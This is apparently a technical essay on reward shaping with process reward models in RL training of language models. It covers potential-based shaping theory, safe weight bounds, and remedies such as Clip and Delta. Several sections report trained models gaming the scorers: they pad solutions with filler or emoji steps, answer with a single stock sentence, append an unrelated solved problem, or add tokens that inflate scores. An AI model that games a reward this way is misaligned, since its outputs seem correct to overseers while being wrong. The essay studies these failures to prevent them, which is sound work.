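| β | Outcome reward alone | Outcome reward plus summed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | above 99.9% | below 0.1% |
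| 0.5 | 94.5% | 20.8% |
| 5 | 74.0% | 62.3% |

A large β keeps the model close to the reference's 70% with either reward. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the answers with the highest total reward, and tied answers keep their relative proportions from the reference. A difference in bonus has little effect when it is small compared with β, but largely determines the model's choice when it is several times larger than β. For example, deducting 0.01 per step gives S an advantage of 0.02 over P, which multiplies the odds of S against P by 1.04 at β = 0.5 and by 55 at β = 0.005.

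Some methods, such as Balasundaram and Rameshwar's, cap the divergence and adjust β until the optimum reaches the cap. Doubling all rewards then leaves the optimum unchanged, because β doubles too. Shaping still preserves the optimum, but a bonus that differs between answers generally changes it, because it changes their relative rewards.

This account holds only approximately for GRPO, because GRPO's normalisation makes the objective non-linear. Its usual penalty on each token also covers only that token's own divergence, although an early token affects the divergence at later tokens too. Yao and colleagues therefore add the later log ratios to each token's penalty, after computing the advantages.

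### Discounting

The formula for complete answers generally fails when γ is below 1 and the penalty is discounted along with the reward, as in the objective that Galashov and colleagues use. Each intermediate soft value appears as V(s) in one factor and γV(s) in another, which leaves a remainder of (1 − γ)V(s) at each intermediate prefix. The soft Bellman equation still gives the optimum, and the proof for shaping still works.

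Suppose γ = 0.9 and the reference chooses between W and the shared opening at the first step, then between S and P at the second, with no other choices. The outcome reward alone gives S, P and W probabilities of 72.9%, 19.9% and 7.2%. The discount raises the probability of the short answer, and it raises W's a little because it makes all right answers worth less. Shaping with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves these figures unchanged. Shaping with the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) changes them to 64.2%, 24.7% and 11.1%. W gains the most in proportion because it loses its accumulated potential latest.

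## Why every step reward is a potential difference in text generation

Under the KL penalty, a step reward changes the optimum only through the total bonus that each finished answer receives. The same is true without the penalty, because every step reward in text generation has the potential-based form, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), including the summed scores that made the wrong answer, W, optimal. Showing that a reward has this form therefore does not prove that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, although designers often conclude that it does.

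### Prefixes form a tree

Only one sequence of steps leads to each prefix, and no prefix recurs because text only grows. The prefixes therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root and each finished answer at the end of its own branch. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, calls such processes history-injective, because the current state identifies the history that produced it.

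Siboni uses the tree to correct training updates that reuse old samples, but it also turns any step reward into a potential difference. Give the prompt potential 0, and give every other prefix the sum of the step rewards on the one path that leads to it:

Φ(sₜ) = F₀ + F₁ + … + Fₜ₋₁.

The next step adds its own reward to the sum, so with γ = 1

Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) = Fₜ.

This holds whatever F measures, whether a PRM score or a reward for exclamation marks. F may also depend on the action, because each action leads to its own next prefix. The only requirement is that a step's reward does not depend on text written after it.

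For the three sample answers, with the PRM scores as step rewards, the construction gives these potentials:

| Answer | Step scores | Potential after each step |
|---|---|---|
| S (short, correct) | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8, 1.7 |
| P (padded, correct) | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 1.7, 2.6, 3.5 |
| W (long, wrong) | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.8, 1.7, 2.6, 3.5, 4.4, 5.0 |

With a discount factor below 1, the potential needs a correction that grows with the depth of the prefix:

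Φ(sₜ) = (F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹Fₜ₋₁) / γᵗ.

For S at γ = 0.9, the potentials are 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.889 after the first step and 1.61/0.81 ≈ 1.988 after the second. The formula then gives 0.9 × 1.988 − 0.889 = 0.9, which matches the second score.

Given F, the designer can choose only the potential of the prompt. At γ = 1, changing it shifts every other potential by the same amount, so the final potentials of W and S always differ by 3.3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is therefore right, in a trivial sense, that PRM scores are a form of potential-based shaping, but the guarantee it attaches to them doesn't follow.

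Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, reach a similar conclusion by working backwards in their study of exploration rewards. They note that any reward is a potential difference if the potential at each step is minus the bonus still to come. This potential appears to meet Grześ's condition that a finished run have potential 0, because no bonus remains at the end. But the potential of a prefix depends on what the model writes next. After the first step that S and P share, it is −0.9 if the model finishes as S and −2.7 if it goes on as P. A terminal potential of 0 preserves the optimal policy only if the potential of each earlier prefix doesn't depend on later choices.

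### Where the 1999 theorem stands

The summed scores are potential-based and still change the optimal policy, which seems to contradict the sufficiency half of the 1999 theorem. But for γ = 1, the theorem assumes that every run ends in the same absorbing state. Whether text generation has such a state depends on how we define its states.

Han and Hu send the model to an absorbing state when it emits the end-of-sequence token. If all answers end in the same absorbing state, that state must have a single potential. The last step of S earns 0.9 from a prefix with potential 0.8, so the end state's potential would have to be 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. The last step of W earns 0.6 from a prefix with potential 4.4, so the same potential would have to be 4.4 + 0.6 = 5.0. No potential satisfies both, so the summed scores are not potential-based if all answers share an end state.

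*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) treats every text that contains the end token as a separate absorbing state. S can then end at a potential of 1.7 and W at 5.0, which makes the summed scores potential-based. But this description violates the theorem's assumption of one absorbing state, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. The model, the rewards and the optimal policies are the same as in the description with one absorbing state.

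The necessity half is consistent with this, because its proof requires two routes to the same state. Two routes never lead to the same unfinished prefix, but if all answers finish in a shared end state, any two of them give two routes from the prompt to that state.

The original necessity result also covered every conceivable set of transitions, including jumps between unrelated texts. Jenner and colleagues prove necessity under a much weaker assumption, that wherever two next states are possible, the agent has separate actions that can lead to them. Text generation meets this condition because each token leads to its own prefix. For endless runs with γ below 1, they show that a bonus preserves the optimal policies for every reward exactly when all runs from the same starting state collect the same total bonus. Their version also requires the potential to be bounded. In their example, two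 endless paths lead away from a starting point. Every reward there is a potential difference, as in text, but most rewards favour one path over the other.

To fit this setting, a finished answer becomes a state that loops to itself forever with no reward or bonus. Its potential must then satisfy γΦ − Φ = 0, which forces Φ = 0 if the discount factor γ is below 1. At γ = 1, the value that most work on reasoning models uses, every Φ satisfies the equation, so the potential formula does not rule out a nonzero terminal potential.

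### What each finished answer keeps

If the prompt has potential 0, the terminal potential of an answer y equals B(y), the answer's total bonus from its step rewards. If the prompt has potential 0.5 instead, B(y) is the terminal potential minus 0.5. A step reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for every possible outcome reward exactly when B(y) is the same for all answers to a given prompt.

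If B(y) is constant, adding F changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same. The converse follows from the zero-reward argument of Jenner and colleagues. If the outcome reward is 0 for every answer, all policies are optimal without the step reward, and they all stay optimal only if every answer gets the same bonus.

The constant may differ between prompts, because the model doesn't choose its prompt, but for each prompt it must be the same for answers cut off at the length limit as for finished ones. With a discount factor γ below 1, the discounted total, γᴺΦ(s_N) for an answer of N steps, must be constant. Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for γ below 1. Apart from changes to transitions that never occur, a change of reward shifts the return of every possible run by the same constant exactly when it is potential-based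 shaping with terminal potentials of 0 and the same potential for all starting states. Their potential is the difference in future return between the old and new rewards.

A developer can test for invariance without finding a potential, by adding up the step rewards of two finished answers to the same prompt. If the sums differ, the step rewards change the optimal policy for at least one outcome reward.

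If the outcome reward is known to be 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, exact invariance requires less. All right answers must receive the same total bonus, and every wrong answer's total must be less than 1 above that. Skalse and colleagues set a stricter condition for a known reward because they compare the best actions at every prefix, including prefixes that an optimal policy never reaches. Once a solution can no longer reach a right answer, every way of finishing it is equally good under the outcome reward, so the total bonuses for those endings must also be equal.

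### How large a step reward can safely be

Few proposed step rewards give every answer the same total. Weak preservation, under which some of the old optima may be lost, still holds if the totals differ by a small enough amount.

Suppose the designer multiplies the step rewards by a weight w, and let b(y) be the unweighted total for answer y. The spread is the largest b(y) minus the smallest, over all answers the model could give to the prompt. The outcome gap is the difference between the reward for a right answer and the reward for a wrong one. With a right-or-wrong reward, as in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), the gap is 1. Weak preservation holds if

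w × spread < outcome gap.

A wrong answer can gain at most w × spread over a right one in step rewards, but it loses the outcome gap. If w × spread is less than the gap, every right answer has a higher total than every wrong one, and an optimal policy writes only right answers. This bound is also necessary if the designer doesn't know in advance which answers are right, because the answer with the largest b(y) might be wrong and the one with the smallest might be the only right one. A weight that violates the bound would then make the wrong answer at least as good as the right one.

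A potential-based reward can favor wrong answers if the designer uses the latest step's score as each prefix's potential and forgets to set the potential of finished answers to 0. Each answer's total then includes its last score times the weight, minus a prompt term that is the same for every answer. For example, with a weight of 2 and the prompt term left out, a wrong answer that ends on a score of 0.95 totals 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, while a right answer that ends on 0.4 totals 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8. The model therefore earns more by writing the wrong answer. The two scores differ by 0.55, so weak preservation needs a weight below 1/0.55 ≈ 1.82. Scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so any weight below 1 is safe, however long the solution is.

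Summed scores are worse because their spread grows with the number of steps. If each score lies between 0 and 1 and a solution can have up to T steps, a long wrong answer can total almost T while a one-step right answer totals almost nothing. The safe weight is then about 1/T, which is 0.2 for solutions of at most five steps and 0.002 for solutions of at most 500 steps.

The length limit usually counts tokens rather than steps. With a limit of 8,000 tokens and a line break to mark each step, a model could write 4,000 one-token steps. The safe weight would then fall to 0.00025, so a perfect score on one step would add 1/4,000 of the reward for a right answer.

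The bound covers the worst case, so some sets of answers allow a larger weight. Among S, P and W, the spread is 5.0 − 1.7 = 3.3, which gives a safe weight of 0.30 regardless of which of the three are correct. The actual threshold was ⅔, because the padded answer P is correct and receives 3.5 in step rewards.

Padding right answers to the same length as wrong ones helps them compete, but it closes the gap in total step reward only if the scorer rates the padded right answer as highly per step as the wrong one. If the steps of the best wrong answer average 0.95 and those of the best right answer average 0.90, both at the maximum length of T steps, the wrong answer leads by 0.05T. The safe weight is then 20/T, or 0.1 for 200 steps, which is larger than before but shrinks at the same rate as T grows. Padding also makes the best right answer 200 steps long, even if the problem needs far fewer.

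The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses log probabilities as step scores, which have a different problem because they have no lower bound. If the scorer wrongly rates one step of a right answer at 0.001, that answer loses 6.9, so even a comparison between two answers may need a weight below 0.15. No positive weight is safe for every possible score unless the developer clips the scores.

The outcome gap can also be smaller than 1. If the outcome reward is the fraction of ten unit tests that a program passes, the best and second-best results differ by 0.1, and the safe weight is ten times smaller than with a gap of 1. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* uses a score for whether a summary follows from its source document. If such a score can take any value between its extremes, the second-best result can be arbitrarily close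 to the best, and the bound does not guarantee that any positive weight is safe for a step reward that differs between answers.

### Tool calls with random results

Some models call tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The tool inserts text that the model didn't write, and the same call may return different text each time. Siboni points out that the process stays history-injective if the state records each result. The prefixes still form a tree, so adding up the step rewards along the path to each prefix still gives a potential.

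The test for exact invariance is more lenient when tools return random results, because finished transcripts can differ through luck as well as choice. Every policy must have the same expected total step reward, but individual transcripts can have different totals. Suppose a search returns a useful page half the time, whatever the query, and the step reward is 0.4 for a useful page and −0.4 for a useless one. Each search earns 0 on average, so no policy gains anything by searching more or less. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of reward change redistribution among next states. If a useless page earned 0 instead of −0.4, each search would add 0.2 on average, and the model would gain by searching until it ran out of space.

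The weight bound for weak preservation, by contrast, fails when the tools are random. It relied on a full point between right and wrong answers, but the model now chooses between chances of success, which can be close together. Suppose one tool leads to a right answer 70% of the time and another 65% of the time, and the step reward gives 0.1 for using the second. The expected totals are 0.70 and 0.75, so using the worse tool maximizes total reward, even though the spread of 0.1 in step rewards is far below the outcome gap of 1.

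There is still a limit on how much accuracy the step reward can take away. Let d be w × spread, the most that one transcript can gain over another in weighted step rewards. A policy that is optimal with the step reward has at least as high a total as the most accurate policy, and its weighted step rewards are at most d higher. Its chance of a right answer is therefore at most d below the best possible. In the example, the model's chance of a right answer falls by 0.05, and the limit is 0.1.

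### When the context loses its history

Agents that work for a long time can fill the context, the text a model can read at once. Developers then delete old text or replace it with a summary. The full histories still form a tree, but the contexts the model sees may not, because two different histories can leave the same summary and a context can recur within a run.

Suppose an agent earns 0.2 for reading a file, and a summary then returns its context to exactly what it was before. The agent reads the file again and earns another 0.2. A potential defined on the full record can rise by 0.2 each round, but a potential defined on the visible context cannot, because it has the same value whenever the context is the same. Like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent, this agent can keep collecting reward by returning to the same state, so some step rewards are not potential differences on the visible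 context.

Jenner and colleagues describe a way to check whether a step reward is a potential difference when routes merge. They call a pair of two-step routes with the same start and end a diamond. If the step reward is a potential difference, both routes must have the same total. For example, an agent might run the tests and then read the error log, or do these in the opposite order, and end with the same summary. If the step rewards are 0.3 and 0.1 in one order and 0.1 and 0.5 in the other, the totals are 0.4 and 0.6, so no potential defined on the visible contexts can produce them. In a tree, different routes never meet, so they cannot form a diamond, and every step reward is a potential difference.

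The total-bonus test applies with or without merging because it compares complete runs. If every run from a prompt has the same total bonus, the step reward adds the same constant to every policy's return, however much of the history the model can see.

Like changing the scorer between two steps, shortening the context can break a shaping reward that was correct before. If the summary has a lower potential than the text it replaces, the agent keeps the difference as extra reward, so it gains more by writing worse-scoring summaries. Developers can prevent this by treating the replacement as a separate step, with a reward equal to the change in potential.

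## Summed step scores and padded solutions, 2022–2024

Summing PRM scores can change the optimal policy, because longer answers have more scores to add and finished answers therefore almost never get the same total. Developers summed the scores anyway, using scorers they had built for a different job, picking the best of many finished solutions.

### From ranking solutions to rewarding steps

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues used their scorers both to choose among samples and to train the model. Training with either scorer gave fewer wrong final answers than training on final-answer correctness, under all three decoding methods they tried. One explanation they offer is that the scorers check the reasoning as well as the answer.

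In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labeled steps without human annotators, which made step scores much cheaper. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a model finish it eight times, and label the step good if any of the eight attempts reaches the right answer. A PRM then learns to predict these labels. To rank 256 candidate solutions, they score each one by its lowest-scoring step. Padding can't raise a solution's score under this rule, because an extra step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

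For training, Math-Shepherd built a smaller process reward model from the same kind of labels and used it to give a reward at the end of every step in PPO, a policy-gradient method with a critic. PPO maximises the sum of rewards, so a solution was now valued by the total of its step scores instead of its lowest one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when a scorer rewarded only the whole solution. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3%. Summing the scores did no visible harm here, but the 512-token limit left little room for padding.

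The labels themselves encourage padding. A pointless line after a sound step is also labelled good, because the model can still reach the right answer, so a scorer that rates filler at 0.9 has learned its labels correctly.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, also describes a version with step scores. It standardises all the step scores in the group and credits each token with the sum of the standardised scores from there to the end. For the three sample answers, the mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation 0.087. The first step's credit is 0 in S (short, correct), 1.15 in P (padded, correct) and −1.15 in W (long, wrong). The wrong answer now ranks last, but each extra line that scores 0.9 still adds 0.58, so training favours the padded answer.

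### The sign of the scores

With raw scores between 0 and 1, P gets 1.8 more than S for two lines that add nothing to the solution. Even a line rated 0.1 raises the total, so a model maximising it should keep writing until it reaches the length limit. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about reward functions that language models write for grid-world agents, where a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer runs or delayed endings.

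The log-probability scores in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* have the opposite problem, because every step rated below 1 lowers the total. The sums happen to put the three solutions in a sensible order, with −0.33 for S, −0.54 for P and −1.16 for W. But a right answer with ten steps, each rated 0.9, totals 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, while an answer with no steps totals 0. The model therefore gets a higher reward for giving up on any problem that needs ten such steps.

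When some step scores are positive and others negative, stopping partway can earn more than finishing. Cheng and colleagues show a nine-step solution from their training, with three steps of planning followed by six of solving. Its scores sum to 2.54 over all nine steps and −0.17 over the last six. The planning alone therefore earned 2.71, more than the whole solution, and their model learned to plan without ever solving.

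These problems all come from where the scale puts zero. Adding 0.5 to every step score doesn't change how solutions rank by their worst step, but it raises a solution's summed score by 0.5 per step, which rewards longer solutions.

### Cutting the same text into different steps

A model can also raise a sum without writing anything new. If S's two lines become four half-lines with the same scores as the lines they came from, its total doubles from 1.7 to 3.4. Suppose a designer wants a reward that is immune to this. Let f(s, s′) be the reward for the text that extends prefix s to the longer prefix s′. The division into steps has no effect if, for every prefix m in between,

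f(s, s′) = f(s, m) + f(m, s′).

A potential difference satisfies this, since the Φ(m) terms cancel. Nothing else does. To see why, define Φ(s) = f(s₀, s), the reward for everything from the prompt s₀ to s in one piece. Now take the text from s₀ to s′ and cut it at s. The condition gives

f(s₀, s′) = f(s₀, s) + f(s, s′),

and therefore f(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Finer divisions follow by repeating the cut.

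The earlier result that every step reward in text generation is a potential difference assumes a fixed division into steps, so it doesn't conflict with this. If S is divided into two steps, the potential after its last line is 1.7. If the same text counts as a single step with a score of 0.9, the potential is 0.9. For a reward's total not to depend on where the steps begin and end, each text needs a single potential. If the model marks its steps with line breaks, the designer also has to make the potential ignore them, because texts that differ only in their line breaks could otherwise have different potentials.

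Rewarding each step by the change in the estimated chance of success gives the same total however the solution is divided into steps. If the estimate rises from 0.5 at the prompt to 0.8 and then 0.9, the total reward is 0.4 whether this counts as one step or two. Summed log-probability scores would also have this property if the scorer obeyed the chain rule of probability. For example, if two steps are each rated 0.9, and the second rating assumes that the first step is correct, the scorer would have to rate the merged step 0.81. If it rates the merged step 0.9 instead, merging raises the total reward by 0.105.

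Discounting per step invalidates the result. At γ = 0.9, the same stretch of a solution scores 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31 as one step and 0.81 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.229 as two, so merging steps raises the score. Discounting per token avoids this.

### Padding is a different problem

The proof concerns one fixed text, and padding changes the text. If filler extends prefix s to prefix s′, its total step reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), however many lines it has. That reward is still positive if s′ has a higher potential than s.

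Suppose a line saying that the result has been checked is added to S, and the scorer's rating rises from 0.9 to 0.97. If finished answers keep their potential, the padded answer earns 0.07 more than S. Summing the scores would add 0.97, so this gain is much smaller, and the outcome reward still outweighs it. But an optimal policy would end every solution with whatever sentence raises the score most.

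Giving finished answers a potential of 0 removes this gain, but S and P are then tied, so the reward doesn't push a model that already pads to stop.

### What happened with a summed process reward

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with PPO on a mixed collection of mathematics questions and evaluated it on MATH. A correct answer earned a reward of 5. One run added a score for the whole solution from an outcome reward model, and another added a PRM score at the end of every step, with a weight of 1. They trained the PRM on the same kind of automatic labels as Math-Shepherd.

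The outcome score made no difference, presumably because training already used the true result. With the PRM scores, solutions became much longer and had many more steps, and accuracy fell to less than half that of the untrained model. In one example, the task is to find the tenth term of a short number sequence. The model starts with brief plausible steps such as "Establish formula", rated between 0.93 and 0.98, and ends with steps that contain a single word or an emoji, rated between 0.12 and 0.20. The return was 146.42. No step can score above 1, so a return that high requires at least 142 steps, even if it includes the reward for a correct final answer.

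The model would have earned 5 more by giving a right answer followed by the same filler. Among S, P and W, P scores highest under these weights, with 8.5 against 6.7 for S and 5.0 for W. But 5 is a small part of 146, and a model can raise its return much faster by adding filler than by learning mathematics.

Gao and colleagues then padded a correct solution by hand, adding nonsense steps at the end, repeating a middle step, or repeating the last sentence. The summed PRM score rose steeply in the first two cases. Even with a fixed penalty per step, the padded versions outscored the original given enough repetition, and dividing the scores by the number of steps failed when the last sentence was repeated. In this experiment the PRM was easier to hack than the outcome model, whereas the table comparing the two kinds of scorer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists PRMs as harder to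 hack.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two repairs. Write rₖ for the PRM score of step k in a solution of K steps. Clip replaces it with

min(rₖ − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. Steps that score above η earn 0 and weaker steps lose reward, so filler can't add anything. With η = 0.85, S and P both lose 0.05 and W loses 0.30. The totals still differ between answers, so Clip doesn't give exact invariance. It works as a penalty on steps that the scorer dislikes, and like any penalty it can favour stopping early on hard problems.

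Delta rewards each step with a difference:

- rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for every step before the second-to-last
- rₖ for the second-to-last step
- 0 for the last step

The sum telescopes to r₁, so with a weight of α on the step scores the return of a whole solution is

α·r₁ + outcome reward.

The end of the solution passes the terminal-potential test, because the last score has no effect and nothing is left over, but the start leaves r₁. Ordinary shaping leaves −Φ(prompt), which the model can't influence, whereas r₁ is the score of a step that the model writes. Two right answers whose first steps have different scores therefore get different totals, so exact invariance fails. Weak preservation holds for the total reward, since r₁ can vary by at most 1 and a right answer has a reward of 5.

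However, PPO credits each step with its reward-to-go, not the total. Gao and colleagues prove that under Delta this credit is α·rₖ plus the outcome reward for every step except the last, which receives only the outcome reward. The table shows both quantities with their weights.

| Answer | Delta rewards | Total | Credit at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (short, correct) | 0.8, 0 | 5.8 | 5.8, 5 |
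| P (padded, correct) | −0.1, 0, 0.9, 0 | 5.8 | 5.8, 5.9, 5.9, 5 |
| W (long, wrong) | −0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 |

S and P have the same second line, after which S ends and P continues. Ending has a credit of 5 and continuing has 5.9, so the update favours padding even though S and P have the same total.

The mismatch comes from timing. A policy-gradient method can ignore rewards from before the current step because the current step can't change them. But under Delta, a step can change the previous step's reward, since the reward for step 1 contains the score of step 2. Ignoring that effect leaves each step with its own score as credit. If the designer gave each difference one step later, once both scores were known, the step scores would act only as a baseline after the first step, and the model would learn almost nothing from Delta.

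So Delta guides the model only because its update is not the gradient of its total reward, and the weak-preservation argument doesn't show that it preserves the optimal policy. Between two next steps, training can prefer the one with the higher score even if that step makes the current model up to 20 percentage points less likely to reach a right answer. This limit is the largest score difference, 1, divided by 5.

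Applying Clip before Delta removes the incentive to pad a solution. Clipped scores are never positive, so continuing never receives more credit than stopping, and filler rated above η receives the same credit as stopping.

### How much the repairs gained

Gao and colleagues trained the same model for five epochs with each reward. The table shows its accuracy on MATH with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, and with sampling. The plain and normalised PRM runs collapsed later, so the table includes their early results.

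| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Outcome reward only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| + outcome model's score | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| + summed PRM scores, epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| + normalised PRM scores, epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| + normalised PRM scores, epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| + Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| + Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| + Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

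Normalising the scores, as DeepSeekMath does, delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

The difference between the summed scores and everything else is too large to be plausibly explained by noise. The advantage of Clip and Delta over the outcome reward alone is much less certain. Gao and colleagues compared the combination with the outcome reward on six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. On MATH, sampled accuracy rose by between 0.4 and 1.8 points. Greedy accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.9 points, where half a point is 25 of the 5,000 test problems. They write that the combination helped every model on every measure apart from one greedy score, but in their table the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right also fell slightly for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, from 83.40% to 83.22%.

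This early result came from small models, and it gave much stronger evidence for the failure than for the fix. A later test of Delta on VersaPRM, a PRM that covers subjects beyond mathematics, belongs with the general methods for converting step rewards.

### Later evidence that the scorers are easy to exploit

Summed scores failed again in 2025, when Cheng and colleagues trained with them. Accuracy collapsed at training step 25, with or without an outcome reward. By step 80, average accuracy over five benchmarks was around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which the reward rises quickly while the text becomes long and repetitive and accuracy falls.

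Replacing the sum with something bounded, such as an average or a minimum, removes the direct reward for length but not the reward for writing steps that the scorer rates highly. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that models still inflated their step counts when an average was part of the reward. Cheng and colleagues also saw the opposite problem, answers that consisted of one huge step or contained no reasoning, such as "Happy Birthday." Their PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it rates a harmless line highly even when nothing follows it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also reports empty and single-step answers.

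Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, examined how easily a model can exploit widely used PRMs when step scores are not summed. They used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard high-school competition, with a PRM score as the only reward. For Skywork, a PRM that estimates the chance of success, the reward was the score of the last step. This is equivalent to shaping that keeps the terminal potential but removes the outcome reward, so the best policy is the one that ends on the text the PRM scores highest. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%.

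Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out what had raised the scores. The untrained model's solutions averaged 0.246, the trained model's 0.641, and the reworded ones 0.472. They therefore attribute 43% of the gain to style. Rewording ordinary solutions lowers this kind of score by only about 0.02, so the rewording itself explains little of the drop. The other 57% of the gain is not necessarily due to better reasoning, since accuracy hardly changed.

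The reward was the lowest step score from a Qwen-family PRM that looks for the first wrong step. This reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to 0%. The model being trained had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Some scorers can be fooled without training. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. On eight solutions to problems not used in the search, these tokens raised the average score given by the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model from 0.305 to 0.924. The tokens were largely formatting and connectives such as "Therefore". The same attack barely changed the scores given by the 7-billion-parameter version and failed on the Qwen scorer, although training had fooled that scorer completely.

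The AIME experiment can't show how much damage a PRM does to a capable model. A model this small solves almost no AIME problems to begin with, so its accuracy stayed flat near zero and had little room to fall. The experiment does show that once a model has trained on these PRMs, a high score from them is no evidence of a right answer.

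## Averages, worst steps and first errors in place of sums, 2025–2026

Summed scores grow with the number of steps, while an average, a product or a minimum doesn't. The table shows these three for the sample answers. The last column treats the two lines of S as one step and assumes that the scorer rates it 0.8, the score of its weaker line.

| Combined score | S (short, correct) | P (padded, correct) | W (long, wrong) | S merged into one step |
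|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.833 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.72 | 0.583 | 0.315 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The average, product and minimum all rank the wrong answer last, but they reward different ways of rewriting a correct one. An extra line raises the average whenever it scores above the current average, as the filler in P does. The product ranks solutions as summed log probabilities do, so it discourages necessary steps as well as padding. It also rewards merging steps, which raises the product from 0.72 to 0.8 in this example. Padding can't raise the minimum, and merging leaves it unchanged here. If the scorer rated the merged step 0.9 instead, merging would raise all three.

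If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the probability that the solution contains no error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses the product this way. But when that paper's scorer chose among finished solutions, the last step's score worked marginally better than the product.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts every prefix of a solution as wrong from the first logical error onwards, because each later prefix contains that error. A perfect scorer therefore gives 1 to each step before the error and 0 to the erroneous step and all later ones. The minimum, the product and the last score are then equal. The average is the share of steps before the error, which a model can still raise by splitting its early steps into smaller ones.

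Each of these combined scores acts as a bonus on the finished answer, and because the bonus differs between answers, it fails the test for exact invariance. But if the step scores lie between 0 and 1, so does the bonus, and with a right-or-wrong outcome reward, any bonus weight below 1 still leaves every right answer scoring higher than every wrong one. Some published schemes lose this guarantee because they give the outcome reward too little weight or leave it out.

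### Averages and step inflation

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, tested a reward that Zou and colleagues proposed in 2025. It adds 0.8 times the average step score to 0.2 times the outcome reward, so a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a right one if its average step score is more than 0.25 higher. For example, a wrong answer with an average of 0.95 gets 0.76, and a right one with an average of 0.65 gets 0.72. The three Qwen3 models trained with this reward were less accurate than those trained with plain GRPO, by 1.9, 1.4 and 3.1 percentage points averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks.

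*ScalePRM* leaves the true outcome out altogether. Its scorer is a language model that checks each step in writing, marks it correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. Its training labels required neither human annotators nor known answers. Another model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label of each step. The paper then compares several ways of using this scorer to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. One reward is

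0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (verdict),

where the verdict is 1 or 0. A solution that the scorer accepts gets at least 0.6 and one that it rejects gets at most 0.4, so the verdict always outweighs the step marks. Even so, solutions grew longer throughout training. On one problem, the model used 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at training step 270, spreading simple additions over several lines. This reward led to the lowest accuracy of the four that the paper compares.

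GRPO's normalisation could explain this growth, though the paper has no experiment that isolates the effect. If the scorer marks one step wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds only 0.011 to the reward. But when all 16 solutions in a group get the same verdict, their rewards differ only through the step shares, and normalisation magnifies those differences.

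A variant called selective advantage filters the advantage that GRPO computes from the verdict alone. A token keeps a positive advantage only if the scorer marks its step correct, and a negative one only if the scorer marks its step incorrect. Otherwise its advantage becomes zero. This variant had the highest accuracy, 44.0% averaged over MATH-500 (500 of the MATH problems) and two years of the AIME competition. Training on the verdict alone reached 41.1%, and training on the true answers reached 38%. Each AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 1.1 points of this average, and the 2.9-point lead over the verdict alone amounts to fewer than three AIME problems. Without a penalty on steps, solutions under this variant also grew without limit. The scorer marked few errors in very long solutions, so the filter had little effect.

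Rewarding only the verdict removed the incentive to split steps, but models learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated problem that they could solve. The scorer judged the appended solution and gave full marks, so the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. *ScalePRM* prevents this by giving zero reward unless a solution contains exactly one answer block and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer.

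### When models stop dividing their work into steps

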